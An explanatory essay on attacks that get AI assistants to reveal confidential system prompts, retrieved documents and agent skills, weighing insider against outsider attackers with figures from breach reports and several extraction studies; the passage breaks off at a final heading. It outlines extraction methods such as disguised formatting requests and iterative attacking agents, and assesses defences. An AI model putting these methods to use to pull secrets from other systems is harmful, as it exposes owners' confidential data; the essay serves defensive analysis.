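# Who extracts confidential knowledge from AI assistants: insiders, outsiders and misconfigured public chatbots

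## How an assistant comes to hold secrets, and who can ask for them

Prompt-based knowledge extraction means getting an AI assistant to reveal confidential material by asking for it in ordinary language, which does not require breaking into a server. The assistant may be a shop's help chatbot, a search tool for a company's files or a program that advises engineers. Its owner has given it information that some of its users are not supposed to have.

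A 2024 paper on AI in electricity grids argued that attackers are usually insiders, because organisations should not give sensitive data to public chatbots. It also argued that outsiders become a threat when someone misconfigures a public chatbot. Whether this is right depends partly on how these systems work and what counts as an insider.

### Where the confidential material sits

An assistant is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text how to continue any text it is given. The model alone contains nothing about a firm's customers or last week's equipment failure. Developers have to supply this domain knowledge, the specialist or confidential material the assistant needs for its job, and they usually put it in one of three places.

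The simplest way for an assistant to come to hold secrets is through its system prompt, the instructions and data that a developer puts before the user's message. NIST (2025), the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on AI, gives the example of a line telling the model that it is a helpful financial assistant and should be concise. Many system prompts contain much more. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in the open-source community OWASP's list of security risks, describes prompts that contain database passwords, the permissions of different users and, for a bank's chatbot, the daily transaction limit. OWASP advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. Even users who never obtain the exact wording can work out many of the rules by testing the assistant and watching its replies. A developer who pastes a table of raw data into the system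 prompt should therefore assume that any user might extract it.

OWASP (2026) drew on thousands of real incidents for the 2026 edition of the list. Akamai, a security company, notes that the entry on system prompts has grown into a broader category called "hidden context exposure". This change is sensible because the system prompt is only one of the things that developers give a model but hide from users.

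An assistant can also receive confidential text from a document store. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. Developers do this to make answers more accurate and stop the model from inventing things. The store can hold far more text than a system prompt, such as years of contracts, manuals or incident reports. Only a few passages reach the model at a time, but a patient user can draw out more by asking many questions.

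The last place is outside the assistant, in records it reaches through tools. A tool is a function the assistant can call, for instance to look up an order or query a database. The model produces the request, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's input. An assistant that stores no confidential records may still be able to fetch thousands of them, with the number depending on the access rights of the tool's login.

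### One question, from message to reply

NIST illustrates RAG with a user who asks the financial assistant for the net income of a company called ACME in the first quarter of 2020. The surrounding software first searches the document store and finds a relevant announcement of first-quarter results and a statement of results for the period ending 31 March 2020. It then joins the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved text into one long input, known as the context. The model continues that text piece by piece to produce the answer, which is $2.5 billion, down from $3.6 billion a year earlier. When the user then asks about operating cash flow, the software puts the earlier exchange into the input again, along with the new question.

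When an assistant answers a question from documents, their text is in the model's input, even if the user sees only a figure. If one of the documents also includes an unpublished forecast, the forecast is in the context before the model starts its reply, and only the model's tendency to follow an instruction such as "give only a general summary" keeps it from the user. That protection is weak because, according to NIST, users can obtain database rows or the text of a PDF simply by asking, even when the developer meant the model to summarise them in general terms. NIST also cites researchers who used a small, fixed set of queries to extract more than 60% of the system prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset.

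A language model has no reliable way to treat the developer's words as instructions and everything else as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this problem with SQL injection, an old weakness of websites in which an attacker types a database command into a form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. But a language model receives instructions, documents and user messages as one stream of tokens (the small units of text it processes) and predicts the next token. Developers can label parts of the stream as data, or train models to give priority to instructions, and both make attacks harder. Neither creates a boundary between instructions and data, and David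 C thinks there may never be a complete fix.

He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that has more rights than the person asking and is induced to use those rights on that person's behalf. This closely describes knowledge extraction, in which a user who may not open a file asks an assistant that may. The dependable remedy is access control, the rules on which user may read which data, applied outside the model. If the software never fetches a passage for a particular user, that user can't extract it, however they word the request.

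### What an attacker wants, knows and can do

Security engineers judge a system against a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. They can't say whether an assistant is safe without one, because an assistant that is safe when only ten trusted engineers use it may be unsafe on a public website.

NIST sorts goals into disrupting a system, corrupting its results, compromising privacy and enabling misuse, such as getting harmful instructions out of it. Knowledge extraction belongs under privacy, a heading that in NIST's usage covers proprietary business information as well as personal data. A finer division comes from Alt, Ibisch and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Models*, a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). They distinguish attacks by what the attacker takes:

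- *Instruction extraction* aims at the system prompt, often as preparation for some further attack.
- *Communication extraction* aims at what other users have typed or received.
- *Knowledge base extraction* aims at information in a database or other store that the model can access, including documents that a RAG system copies into the prompt.

Most of the worry about confidential business data concerns knowledge base extraction. The categories overlap when a developer puts raw data in the system prompt. An attacker who extracts that data has taken instructions, judging by where it was stored, but also knowledge, judging by what it contains, which is what matters to the data's owner.

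NIST's scale of attacker knowledge runs from attackers who know everything, including the model's internal parameters, to those who know almost nothing. Someone who only wants a document gains little from the parameters. The name of a project or the way a company numbers its incident reports is more useful, and employees learn these without trying.

Extraction differs most from other attacks on AI in the capability it requires. Some other attacks require control over the training data or the model itself. Extraction needs only what NIST calls query access, the ability to send the assistant messages, which every legitimate user already has. Attackers without query access can use indirect prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in content that the assistant will later read on someone else's behalf. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction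 for a recruiter's AI system to approve it. The same method can send private data out of a system that the attacker has never logged into.

### Insiders and outsiders

In *Defining Insider Threats*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. This includes contractors, vendors and repair staff as well as employees. Insider threat is the potential for such a person to use that access or knowledge to harm the organisation, whether or not they mean to. Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) has nearly the same definition. Both definitions cover people who used to have access, such as a dismissed engineer, which seems right because he still knows what to ask for.

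For an AI assistant, it is useful to define an insider a little more narrowly, as a person, such as an employee or contractor, whom the organisation has given legitimate access to the assistant. An outsider has no such relationship to the organisation. *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (d'Aliberti, Gronberg and Kovba, 2023) instead defines an outsider as someone without approved access to the system. That definition works for a control room but not for a shop's public chatbot, which everyone has permission to use. Visitors to the chatbot are still outsiders, because the shop did not hire them and probably does not know who they are.

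Insiders differ in what they intend. D'Aliberti and colleagues describe a malicious insider as someone who has approved access and intends to abuse it. A careless insider leaks information without meaning any harm. CISA divides carelessness into negligence, where people know the rules and ignore them, and accidents, such as mistyping an email address. Neither source has a term for the curious insider, who asks the company assistant what a colleague earns just to see whether it will answer. She acts on purpose, so she isn't careless, but CISA's "malicious" doesn't fit either, because she has no grievance and no plan to profit. Assistants probably make this kind of insider more common, because typing a question is easier than searching through a personnel folder and feels less like trespassing.

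An organisation may struggle to tell these people apart afterwards. Rex Booth, the security chief at the software company SailPoint, says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* that when someone uses valid credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a stolen account. Criminals also sometimes recruit employees, which can blur the line between insiders and outsiders. CISA revised its insider threat guide in September 2026, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that the new material on AI covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive and does not assess AI's wider role in insider incidents.

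### May they talk to it, and may they read what is behind it?

An organisation must decide whether each user may talk to an assistant and whether that user may read the data behind it. Authentication, which checks who a user is before letting them in, enforces the first decision, and access control enforces the second. Organisations often make one decision and forget the other. The answers to the two questions can combine in four ways.

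| May talk to the assistant? | May read the data behind it? | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A nurse asks the hospital's assistant for her own ward's hygiene rules. |
| Yes | No | An office worker asks the company assistant for a colleague's salary. |
| No | Yes | An accountant may open the payroll files but has no login for the assistant. |
| No | No | A passer-by has no business with a firm's internal assistant or its files. |

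When the nurse gets her answer, the product is working as intended. The accountant loses some convenience but can open the files directly. Extraction matters when a person can talk to the assistant but isn't allowed to read the data, as with the office worker.

The words "in practice" cover people like the passer-by, who officially has no access to anything. If someone publishes the internal assistant without a login, he can talk to it as freely as the office worker can. This is a misconfiguration, meaning a setting that gives a chatbot more users or more data than its owner intended. Another example is a developer connecting a public chatbot to the full customer database when it was built to answer questions about opening hours.

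Insiders and outsiders can thus end up with the same access to an assistant that holds secrets. The grid paper in effect argues that employees get this access in the normal course of work, while strangers get it only through somebody's error.

### Two problems that look similar

An employee who pastes a confidential contract into ChatGPT leaks data she was allowed to read into an outside company's system. Alt and colleagues warn that the operator may access the data and possibly use it to train future models. d'Aliberti and colleagues give this kind of leak as their example of a careless insider, and mention that Samsung and Northrop Grumman responded with policies on the use of public chatbots. News reports often confuse it with extraction, in which data leaves an assistant that the organisation itself set up and reaches a person who was not allowed to read it. Policies on the use of public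 chatbots do not prevent extraction.

Attackers can also sometimes recover a model's training data, because models memorise some of the text they learn from. According to Alt and colleagues, this is possible even when a passage occurred only once or a few times. The results can be unreliable; NIST notes that a model may attach a piece of personal information to the wrong person. A RAG system can withhold a document from one user and supply it to another, but an organisation cannot restrict memorised text in this way, because it is stored in the parameters the model uses to answer everyone. A company that fine-tunes a model, or trains it further, on its own confidential files therefore gives up the chance to decide user by user who may draw on them.

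## A control-room assistant for an electricity grid

A smart grid is an electricity network whose digital meters and sensors send data to the company that runs it. Researchers have proposed using language models in smart grids for jobs such as spotting damaged equipment, analysing documents and scheduling the charging of electric cars. In *Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid*, Li, Yang and Sun (2024) asked how someone might attack a model doing one of these jobs. They argue that people who extract confidential data are mostly insiders.

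Their example of confidential material is the grid's configuration. Suppose a company gives a control-room assistant the full configuration, with every line, substation and limit, so that staff can ask about it. The assistant should answer specific questions, such as whether a certain line can carry more power tonight, without printing the whole configuration. The full file could be very useful to a saboteur, who would gain little from a single answer.

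### Two threat models

Li and colleagues write the normal working of an assistant as

Output = LLM(Input | Prompt)

The vertical bar means "given". Input is what the user types. Prompt is what the developer supplied beforehand, which here includes the domain knowledge as well as the instructions. They write domain knowledge extraction as

LLM(Manipulated Input | Prompt) → Prompt

The attacker words the input so that the model outputs its own prompt, including the raw data. The formula has no term for the user's identity, which is accurate because the model receives the same text whether a chief engineer or a stranger typed it. Any claim about insiders therefore has to rest on who can type into the assistant.

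The paper assumes only that the attacker can send messages and read the replies, and has a general idea of what the assistant is for.

The other threat model in the paper, bad data injection, has the same left-hand side and a different result:

LLM(Manipulated Input | Prompt) → Wrong Output

Here the utility uses a model to sort messages from the public, such as customer reports and social media posts, and to flag the ones that need attention. Anyone can submit a message, so the attacker can be an outsider. The attacker aims to mislead the operators, for example by getting the model to classify a blackout report as a thank-you letter. To do this, the attacker needs to know roughly what the system is for and what answers it gives, and may be able to guess this or learn it from the utility's privacy policy. The output goes to the staff, so the attacker never sees it.

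Li and colleagues tested this attack on 423 messages about energy events. The model had to label each message as related or unrelated to an incident at a renewable energy facility. GPT-4 labelled 93.8% of normal messages correctly. When the researchers added text that pushed it towards a fixed or reversed answer, its accuracy fell to between 43% and 52%, about the same as random guessing.

An outsider who can't see any output can thus do real damage but can't steal data, because extraction needs a way for the data to get back to the attacker. In the grid paper's scheme, only someone who reads the assistant's replies has such a way. Indirect prompt injection is an exception, but the scheme fits an assistant that only prints answers on a control-room screen.

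### From good practice to insiders

The argument about insiders has four steps:

1. Good practice is to keep sensitive information out of chatbots that the public can use.
2. Sensitive grid data will therefore sit in internal assistants.
3. The people who can send messages to an internal assistant and read its replies are those with legitimate access.
4. So the people who extract such data will mostly be insiders.

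The argument is weakest where it moves from what organisations should do, in the first step, to what they actually do, in the second. The second step is true only as far as organisations follow the advice. A company that has never thought about the risk may well put sensitive data in a public chatbot without anyone noticing.

The step about legitimate access depends on a decision about scope. Li and colleagues leave unauthorised access to firewalls and other general network controls because it affects the whole grid network and isn't specific to language models. This is a fair way for engineers to divide the work, but it also excludes from the threat model intruders who get into the company's network and strangers who find an internal assistant with no login. With these people excluded, it isn't surprising that those who remain are insiders.

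Li and colleagues strengthened this claim when they revised their paper. In the first version, from May 2024, they wrote only that they "primarily consider insider attackers", which describes what they chose to study. In the later version, they wrote that insider attackers are more common. They counted no incidents, so this remains an inference from good practice. Only incident records could show whether it is right.

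The paper doesn't discuss why an insider would bother to extract confidential knowledge from the assistant. A control-room engineer can probably open the configuration file already and has no need to trick the assistant into printing it. People with narrower access, such as a contractor on a short job or a clerk who answers customers' questions about outages, have more reason to try. How many of them can use the assistant depends on how widely the company shares it. If only engineers with full clearance can use it, extraction may not be worthwhile for any insider.

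In the later version, Li and colleagues add an exception for outsiders. They accept that outsiders become a threat when a company misconfigures a user-facing chatbot so that it can reach data its users have no right to see. A visitor to a utility's billing chatbot can send messages, read the replies and learn its purpose from the welcome page. The paper doesn't assume that an insider has any more access or knowledge than this, so the same formula applies to the visitor.

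### The experiment with meter data

To test extraction, Li and colleagues used figures that the US Energy Information Administration collects every month from a sample of electric utilities. They kept six columns: the month, the utility's number, name and state, and totals for two kinds of automated meter. They split the table into groups of ten rows. In each test, they put one group into the system prompt and told the model to give out only aggregated information. Under this instruction, a user could learn a total but not a particular company's figure.

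The researchers first asked each model plainly for all the data 100 times, using different groups of rows. They then ran another 100 tests on the same groups with requests crafted to get the model to give more than its instructions allowed. The first version of the paper tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the later version tested five models. Every model withheld the detailed data when asked plainly but disclosed all of it in every test with a crafted request.

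These unusually clear results show that the model's refusal of the obvious question was almost no evidence that the data were safe. A company that tested its assistant by asking it to reveal everything would have seen 100 refusals in a row and might have concluded that the defence worked.

The experiment is a limited model of a real control room. It used public statistics in place of secrets, and its ten rows are far fewer than a grid's configuration would fill. The only defence was an instruction in the prompt, with no filter on the replies and no access control. The researchers wrote the requests themselves, so the tests don't show how quickly a curious employee with no training would find a wording that works. They varied the data from test to test, so the 100 successes show that the attack did not depend on which rows the model held, but are weaker evidence of how attackers of differing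 skill would do.

The experiment also did not test the claim about insiders. The researchers gave themselves only the ability to send messages and read replies, so the results would have been the same if they had imagined a website visitor instead of an employee.

The finding was not entirely new in 2024. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito had already given the problem a formal threat model in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023). In their model, a service combines a secret prompt *p* with a user's query *q*, and the attacker sends a series of queries and uses the replies to guess *p*. They allowed about 100 queries and counted a guess as an approximate success if it contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order. With simple requests, they recovered 86% of prompts from GPT-4 and 87.5% from GPT-3.5, for less than a dollar per prompt on GPT-4. Their attacker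 was a user of a commercial service who wanted to copy its prompt and did not have to work for the company.

### What studies of 2026 found on newer models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now outdated. Developers have since trained models to protect their instructions better, and studies published in 2026 show how much this helps.

The study closest in design to the grid experiment is *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* by Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026). They wrote 80 system prompts containing made-up secrets such as access keys, and kept the 46 that the models consistently protected against direct requests. They then asked seven models for the same material, disguising the request as a harmless text-formatting task. With one common format for configuration files, the models leaked at least part of the protected content in 50% to 96% of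 cases, depending on the model. With Morse code, the rate never exceeded 20%. The researchers suggest that models treat a request for a structured file as ordinary office work rather than as an attempt to extract a secret.

Sahu and colleagues then had another model rewrite the system prompts, turning a loose request for secrecy into explicit rules that took priority over anything the user asked. Leak rates with the same configuration format fell to between 4% and 63%. That is a large improvement for a change of wording, but no operator would accept even a 4% leak rate for a grid's configuration. These figures don't carry over directly to the strongest models, because most of the seven models tested were small or already old, including GPT-3.5, and the study counted a partial leak as a success.

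Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, tested 41 commercial models in January 2026, including GPT-5.2-codex and Claude Opus 4.5. They let an AI agent do the attacking. The agent had 28 techniques, half of them single requests and half conversations of several turns, and up to 20 attempts per model. It chose among techniques by a rule that adds a bonus for novelty to past success:

score = *r* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*)

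*r* is the technique's success rate so far, *N* is the total number of attempts, *n* is the number of attempts with this technique, and *c* is a constant that sets how much novelty counts. A technique scores high if it has often worked or if the agent has hardly tried it, so the agent doesn't repeat a failed approach for long. No person has to write the requests, which partly answers the worry that extraction takes skill.

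Zheng and colleagues report successfully extracting system prompts from all 41 models, 33 of them with a single request. But they didn't know most of the true system prompts, so they counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts and different techniques produced similar answers, with a consistency score of at least 0.7. Only 2% of the extractions were verbatim, 29% were detailed descriptions with specific rules, and 68% gave little more than the model's identity and generic principles about being helpful and harmless.

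A model could give such generic answers consistently from its training, without revealing any hidden text. It can also be consistently wrong: 11 of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never gave the right one. Where the researchers could check accuracy, however, it closely tracked consistency, and the prompt they extracted from xAI's Grok was close in meaning to the one xAI had published. The study is convincing evidence that models will talk about their instructions, but much weaker evidence that an attacker could get an exact table of figures out of them, and an approximate answer is often useless for meter data or line limits.

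Their test of defences is more useful to a grid company, because in that test the researchers knew the true prompts. They measured how similar in meaning the extracted text was to the original on four models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast. With no defence, the average similarity was 0.719. A simple instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered it by only 6.0%, and on Claude Opus 4.5 the score rose slightly. A long instruction describing the known attack techniques lowered the average by 18.4%, to 0.587. The grid experiment relied on a simple instruction, which remains a poor defence on these far better models.

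### Agents that carry a company's methods

Many assistants are now agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Developers often give them skills, which are packages of instructions, and sometimes scripts, that the agent loads when needed. A skill can contain an expert's whole way of working, which makes that domain knowledge easy to copy and resell.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents*, generated 120 requests and tried them on an agent running five different models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. With no added defence and up to three tries per request, plain requests produced an exact copy of the target skill 48% of the time on average, and the best variation reached 72%. Plain requests always failed in the grid experiment, but the model there had been told to withhold the details. The target skill was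 a popular public one, so this study, like the grid paper, has the weakness of using public material in place of secrets.

In *SEEK*, Gui, Zheng and colleagues (2026) avoided that weakness by attacking 40 skills from eight real scientific research platforms, with the platforms' own protections in place. They counted an attack as successful if the reply scored at least 0.7 out of 1. For open-source platforms, the score measured similarity to the real skill, while for closed ones it relied mainly on the consistency of the answers. All eight platforms leaked at least one skill, and four leaked every skill tested in response to a single direct request.

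The platform Biomni shows why refusals can mislead a tester. It revealed none of its six skills in response to either a direct request or a fixed, more elaborate one. An attacking program that could try up to 20 times and change its approach obtained all six, after 5.7 rounds on average. SEEK, the researchers' own attacking agent, needed 3.5 rounds. It keeps notes on what each reply revealed, even a partial one, and uses them to make the next request more precise, sometimes in a fresh conversation. The questions would look fairly innocent to a defence that judges each conversation separately.

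The attacker in both studies is an ordinary user of a service. *SEEK* uses the term "authorized user" for a customer with an account, who is as much an outsider as a visitor to a shop's chatbot. The grid paper's advice to keep secrets out of public systems works for a utility, because its customers don't need the grid configuration. A company that sells access to its expertise through an agent can't follow that advice, because the agent needs the confidential skill to serve the people who might steal it. Outsiders are the natural attackers there even if nobody has misconfigured anything. Both studies show who could extract such material, but neither counts real thefts, so they don't show who usually does.

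### Long prompts and hidden output

However, some evidence suggests that longer prompts are harder to extract. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), who did not write the grid paper, collected 150 system prompts, from simple ones of about 100 tokens to commercial ones of more than 4,000. An existing attack performed steadily worse as the prompts became longer and more structured. They developed a better method that recovers the prompt's outline, then fills in one part at a time. On chatbots, it still recovered an average of only 31% of the prompts' important terms, against 20% for the best earlier method. The attacks targeted GPT-4o, an old model, so the results are stronger evidence that long prompts are hard to extract than that newer models resist extraction. They do suggest that success in extracting ten rows of meter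 data does not indicate how much of a full grid configuration an attacker would get.

They also found that extraction got worse when users saw only part of what the model wrote. They had the model produce its reasoning, a record of its tool use and a final answer, and a script passed on only the answer. Their formula for this adds a function *f* to the one in the grid paper:

*y* = *f*(LLM(*x* | *θ*))

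Here *x* is the user's input, *θ* is the secret prompt and *y* is what the user sees. If *f* passes everything on, this is the grid paper's extraction model, in which the attacker reads the full reply. If *f* passes nothing on, the attacker is like the outsider who submits a false blackout report and never sees what happens to it. Most real assistants are somewhere in between, and a developer can choose where. A control-room assistant that returned only a number or a yes or no would reveal much less to an insider than one that writes paragraphs.

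### Keeping the rows away from the model

The 2026 studies also tested stronger defences than an instruction in the prompt. Wang and colleagues built a filter that compares each reply with the protected skill and blocks it if the wording or meaning is too close. In their tests, the filter blocked every exact copy but let through some replies that conveyed part of the content. They warn that an attacker can easily make many attempts and needs to succeed only once.

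Gui and colleagues added a confidentiality policy to one open-source platform, OpenScience, telling its agent to check every reply before sending it. Before the change, direct requests had extracted four of six skills and repeated attempts had extracted five. Afterwards, neither method extracted any. But their agent SEEK still obtained one of the six on its eleventh round, by building on small disclosures it had collected. They ran each combination of platform, skill and method only once, so the exact counts could change if the tests were repeated.

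Another platform, ClawBio, has a stricter mode that resisted all three of the researchers' standard methods, including the repeated attempts, and still did its normal work. The agent receives short descriptions of the available tasks instead of the raw skill files, and asks ordinary software to carry the tasks out. The researchers don't report attacking this mode with SEEK, but it follows the same sound principle as access control outside the model.

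The same design would have protected the meter data in the grid experiment. The model was meant to report aggregates, and a few lines of ordinary code can add up a column and pass on only the total. The company would still have to stop users from working out single figures by asking for totals over very small groups, but software can enforce a minimum group size. The assistant would be less flexible, because control-room engineers want it partly for questions nobody foresaw, and no one will have written functions for those.

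## Are insiders really the more common attackers?

Li and colleagues concluded that insiders are the more common attackers, but they did not count any attacks. Two large annual studies, one by the telecoms company Verizon and one by IBM, count data breaches. Neither reports extraction by prompt separately, so they can't settle the question. They do show how often insiders cause breaches in general, and they provide some evidence of how organisations lose data from AI systems.

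### Verizon's count of breaches

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found external actors in 88% of breaches and internal actors in 12%, down from 18% a year earlier. The report covers more than 22,000 breaches from November 2024 to October 2025, reported by almost a hundred contributors such as police forces, insurers and forensic firms. Verizon counts an event as a breach only if data is confirmed to have reached an unauthorised party. The insider share varies by industry, from 5% in manufacturing to 22% in education, according to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026).

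Most of these insiders exposed data by mistake, by sending files to the wrong person, losing things or putting data online without protection. Deliberate misuse of access accounted for 766 breaches, under 4% of the total. The motive was convenience in 60% of misuse cases, as when an employee emails company files to a personal account to work from home, and money in about a third. If that share holds for all 766, insiders seeking money caused around 250 breaches, or roughly 1% of the total.

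Verizon's categories also don't match the grid paper's. Verizon attributes every breach caused by an error to an internal actor, including those where someone puts a data store online without access controls. If an administrator published a chatbot with no login and a stranger used it to read confidential files, Verizon would probably record an internal actor, while the grid paper would call the stranger an outside attacker. Verizon also counts former employees as external, while CISA counts them as insiders.

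Much of the outsiders' lead comes from ransomware, which appeared in 48% of breaches. Criminals don't need to question a company's chatbot to encrypt its files. Verizon also collected more data in bulk this year on ransomware and large extortion campaigns, and it warns that very common types of breach may be over-represented. Part of the fall in the insider share may therefore come from how Verizon gathered its data. The 88% figure is good evidence that outsiders cause most breaches, but we can infer little from it about who extracts secrets from assistants.

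Other figures for insiders are much higher. d'Aliberti and colleagues cite figures that insiders cause 55% of cybersecurity incidents and that 57% of those insiders act intentionally. Together these imply that deliberate insiders cause about 31% of incidents, many times the share Verizon reports. Some of the gap may come from counting incidents instead of confirmed breaches, but it is too large to quote either number as the insider share without explaining what that number measures.

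The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studies insider risk every year, but its sample can't show whether insiders are the more common attackers either. All 354 organisations in the 2026 study had already had at least one serious insider incident, according to Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem*. The study also counts stolen credentials as insider risk, although Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) notes that thieves commonly get them by phishing, which is mostly the work of outsiders.

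### IBM's figures on AI systems

IBM asked about AI directly in its 2026 study of the cost of data breaches, which Ponemon also carried out. The study covers 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Cost of a Data Breach Reaches Record $5 Million on Average* (2026), the researchers interviewed more than 3,550 security leaders and executives. The law firm Baker Donelson, in *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), puts the share of breaches involving AI systems at 21%, up from 13% a year earlier. The earlier figure was uncertain because another 8% of organisations didn't know whether anyone had breached their AI systems (IBM, 2025).

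The most common causes were in the surrounding systems. IBM (2026) attributes 27% of these AI breaches to compromised applications, plug-ins or interfaces between programs, and another 27% to cloud misconfigurations. This gives some support to the grid paper's exception for outsiders, because misconfiguration seems to be a common way for AI systems to lose data. But cloud misconfigurations include many faults besides a chatbot open to the wrong audience. IBM also studied only organisations that had suffered a breach, so its 27% doesn't measure what share of all assistants are misconfigured.

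Two of the categories in IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) come close to extraction: prompt injection attacks, which cost an average of $5.89 million, and model inversion attacks, which cost an average of $6.07 million. Model inversion means working out a model's training data from its answers, so it wouldn't cover a user who gets an assistant to print a stored document. Prompt injection might cover that user, but it also includes attacks unrelated to stealing data. IBM's summary doesn't separate insiders from outsiders in either category.

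IBM's broader figures don't help much in comparing insiders with outsiders. AICPA & CIMA's *Recent trends in cybersecurity* explains that malicious attacks caused 51% of breaches in the 2025 edition of IBM's report, but this figure combines outsiders with criminal insiders.

The study also leaves out small thefts. According to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), the breaches IBM examined ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 compromised records. An employee who gets a colleague's salary out of the company assistant, or someone who extracts ten rows of meter data, takes far less than that. If most insider extraction is this small, IBM would miss nearly all of it.

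### Worried staff and careless uploads

Surveys of security staff can seem to support the grid paper. *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (Markovic, 2026) describes a survey of 209 security professionals, run by the publisher O'Reilly in September and released in October. Data leaking through commercial AI tools was a main concern for 49% of them, while only 11% worried about prompt injection. More than half said colleagues at least occasionally put sensitive data into AI tools their employer hadn't approved.

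But worry is a poor guide to how often something happens. In the same survey, AI-generated phishing was the attack these professionals met most often, with 55% encountering it in the past year, yet only about a quarter listed it among their top concerns. Mike Loukides of O'Reilly suspects people have got used to phishing. The opposite could be true of insider leaks, which may worry people partly because they are new and hard to see.

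The figures on uploads are much larger but have the same limitation. *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026) describes a June report by the security company Zscaler, which analysed 989.3 billion AI transactions in its own cloud during 2025. Employees sent 18,033 terabytes of company data to AI tools, 93% more than the year before. Zscaler also found more than 410 million ChatGPT-related violations of its customers' data protection rules, up 99%.

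One employee can cause many of these 410 million violations, and some may be attempts that the software stopped, so 410 million is not the number of attackers or leaks. Most of these employees just wanted to work faster. The writing tool Grammarly received 38% of the transferred data and ChatGPT received 21%, which suggests that much of the data leaves while people are correcting their writing.

An upload also isn't an extraction, because the employee was already allowed to read what she pasted in. A company could have many of one and none of the other. The growth in AI use is slightly more relevant. Verizon classes 45% of employees as regular users of AI on their work devices, up from 15% a year earlier. More people therefore know how to question an assistant, but this doesn't show that more of them try to get secrets out of one.

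### Which attacks come to light

Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk expert who wrote an appendix to Verizon's report, explains that an attack enters the data only if it succeeds, someone notices it, and a good enough record of it reaches one of Verizon's contributors. Extraction by an insider will often go unnoticed, because the employee has a valid login and types questions into a tool that the company wants her to use. To find the attempt, someone would have to keep the conversations, read them and know which answers she shouldn't have received.

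Verizon says this makes insider breaches in general hard to detect. It recommends reviewing the recent activity of people with access to sensitive data when they leave, a simple check that has caught many breaches. An employer that catches someone may still prefer to handle the matter privately. Breach notification laws mostly concern personal data, so if a contractor takes part of a grid configuration, the company may have no duty to tell the public.

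Exposed public systems get much more attention. Security researchers search for them, and a striking find is good publicity for the researcher's company. Verizon notes that researchers most often discover misconfigured data stores, and that nobody knows how often someone else copied the data first. A published case of an exposed chatbot may therefore prove that outsiders could get in, even though the researcher is the only outsider known to have done so. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely largely on press reports, so they probably have the same bias.

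Both biases make insiders look rarer than they are, although the records miss some outsiders too. Verizon recorded about 19,700 breaches involving external actors and 766 cases of deliberate misuse. Even if it missed no external breaches, insiders would draw level only if about 25 cases of misuse went unrecorded for each one recorded. That is hard to believe for breaches of all kinds, but easier to believe for extraction from workplace assistants, where a successful theft may leave behind only a chat that looks like work.

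### An invented example with 1,000 assistants

Nobody has counted extraction attempts, so this example uses invented numbers to show what the count would depend on.

Suppose 1,000 internal assistants hold sensitive data, each has 500 users, and 0.1% of those users make one attempt to extract data each year. That makes 1,000 × 500 × 0.001 = 500 insider attempts a year. Suppose also that some of the assistants are open to the internet by mistake, and that outsiders make 30 attempts a year on each of these. Outsiders would then make as many attempts as insiders if about 17 assistants (500 / 30) were exposed.

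In general, if each assistant has *U* users, a share *p* of them try extraction in a year, and each exposed assistant draws *k* outside attempts, the two groups are equal when the share of exposed assistants is

*e* = *Up* / *k*

The total number of assistants drops out. With the invented figures, *e* is 0.5 / 30, or about 1.7%. Small changes around this rate decide which group is more common:

| Share of assistants exposed | Insider attempts | Outsider attempts | Outsiders' share of all attempts |
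|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 500 | 150 | 23% |
| 1.7% | 500 | 510 | 50% |
| 5% | 500 | 1,500 | 75% |
| 10% | 500 | 3,000 | 86% |

The grid paper's claim is therefore reasonable if companies almost never expose their assistants, and wrong if they expose one in twenty. If 1% of users try extraction instead of 0.1%, there are 5,000 insider attempts, and outsiders need about 167 exposed assistants to match them. The rate could easily be that high if asking the assistant what a colleague earns counts as an attempt. How long an assistant stays exposed also matters, because one open for only a month would draw two or three outside attempts instead of 30.

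The result counts against the grid paper's own example, a control-room assistant, which might have only ten users. At the same 0.1% rate, 1,000 such assistants would produce ten insider attempts a year, while a single exposed one would draw 30 from outside. A company that limits access to a few trusted engineers has fewer insiders, so the share of attempts that come from outsiders depends even more on whether it ever misconfigures the login. Such a company is probably also more careful about logins, so the exposure rate has to be measured. Researchers have counted some exposed agents, but calculating a rate also requires the total number of assistants.

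### Attempts and harm

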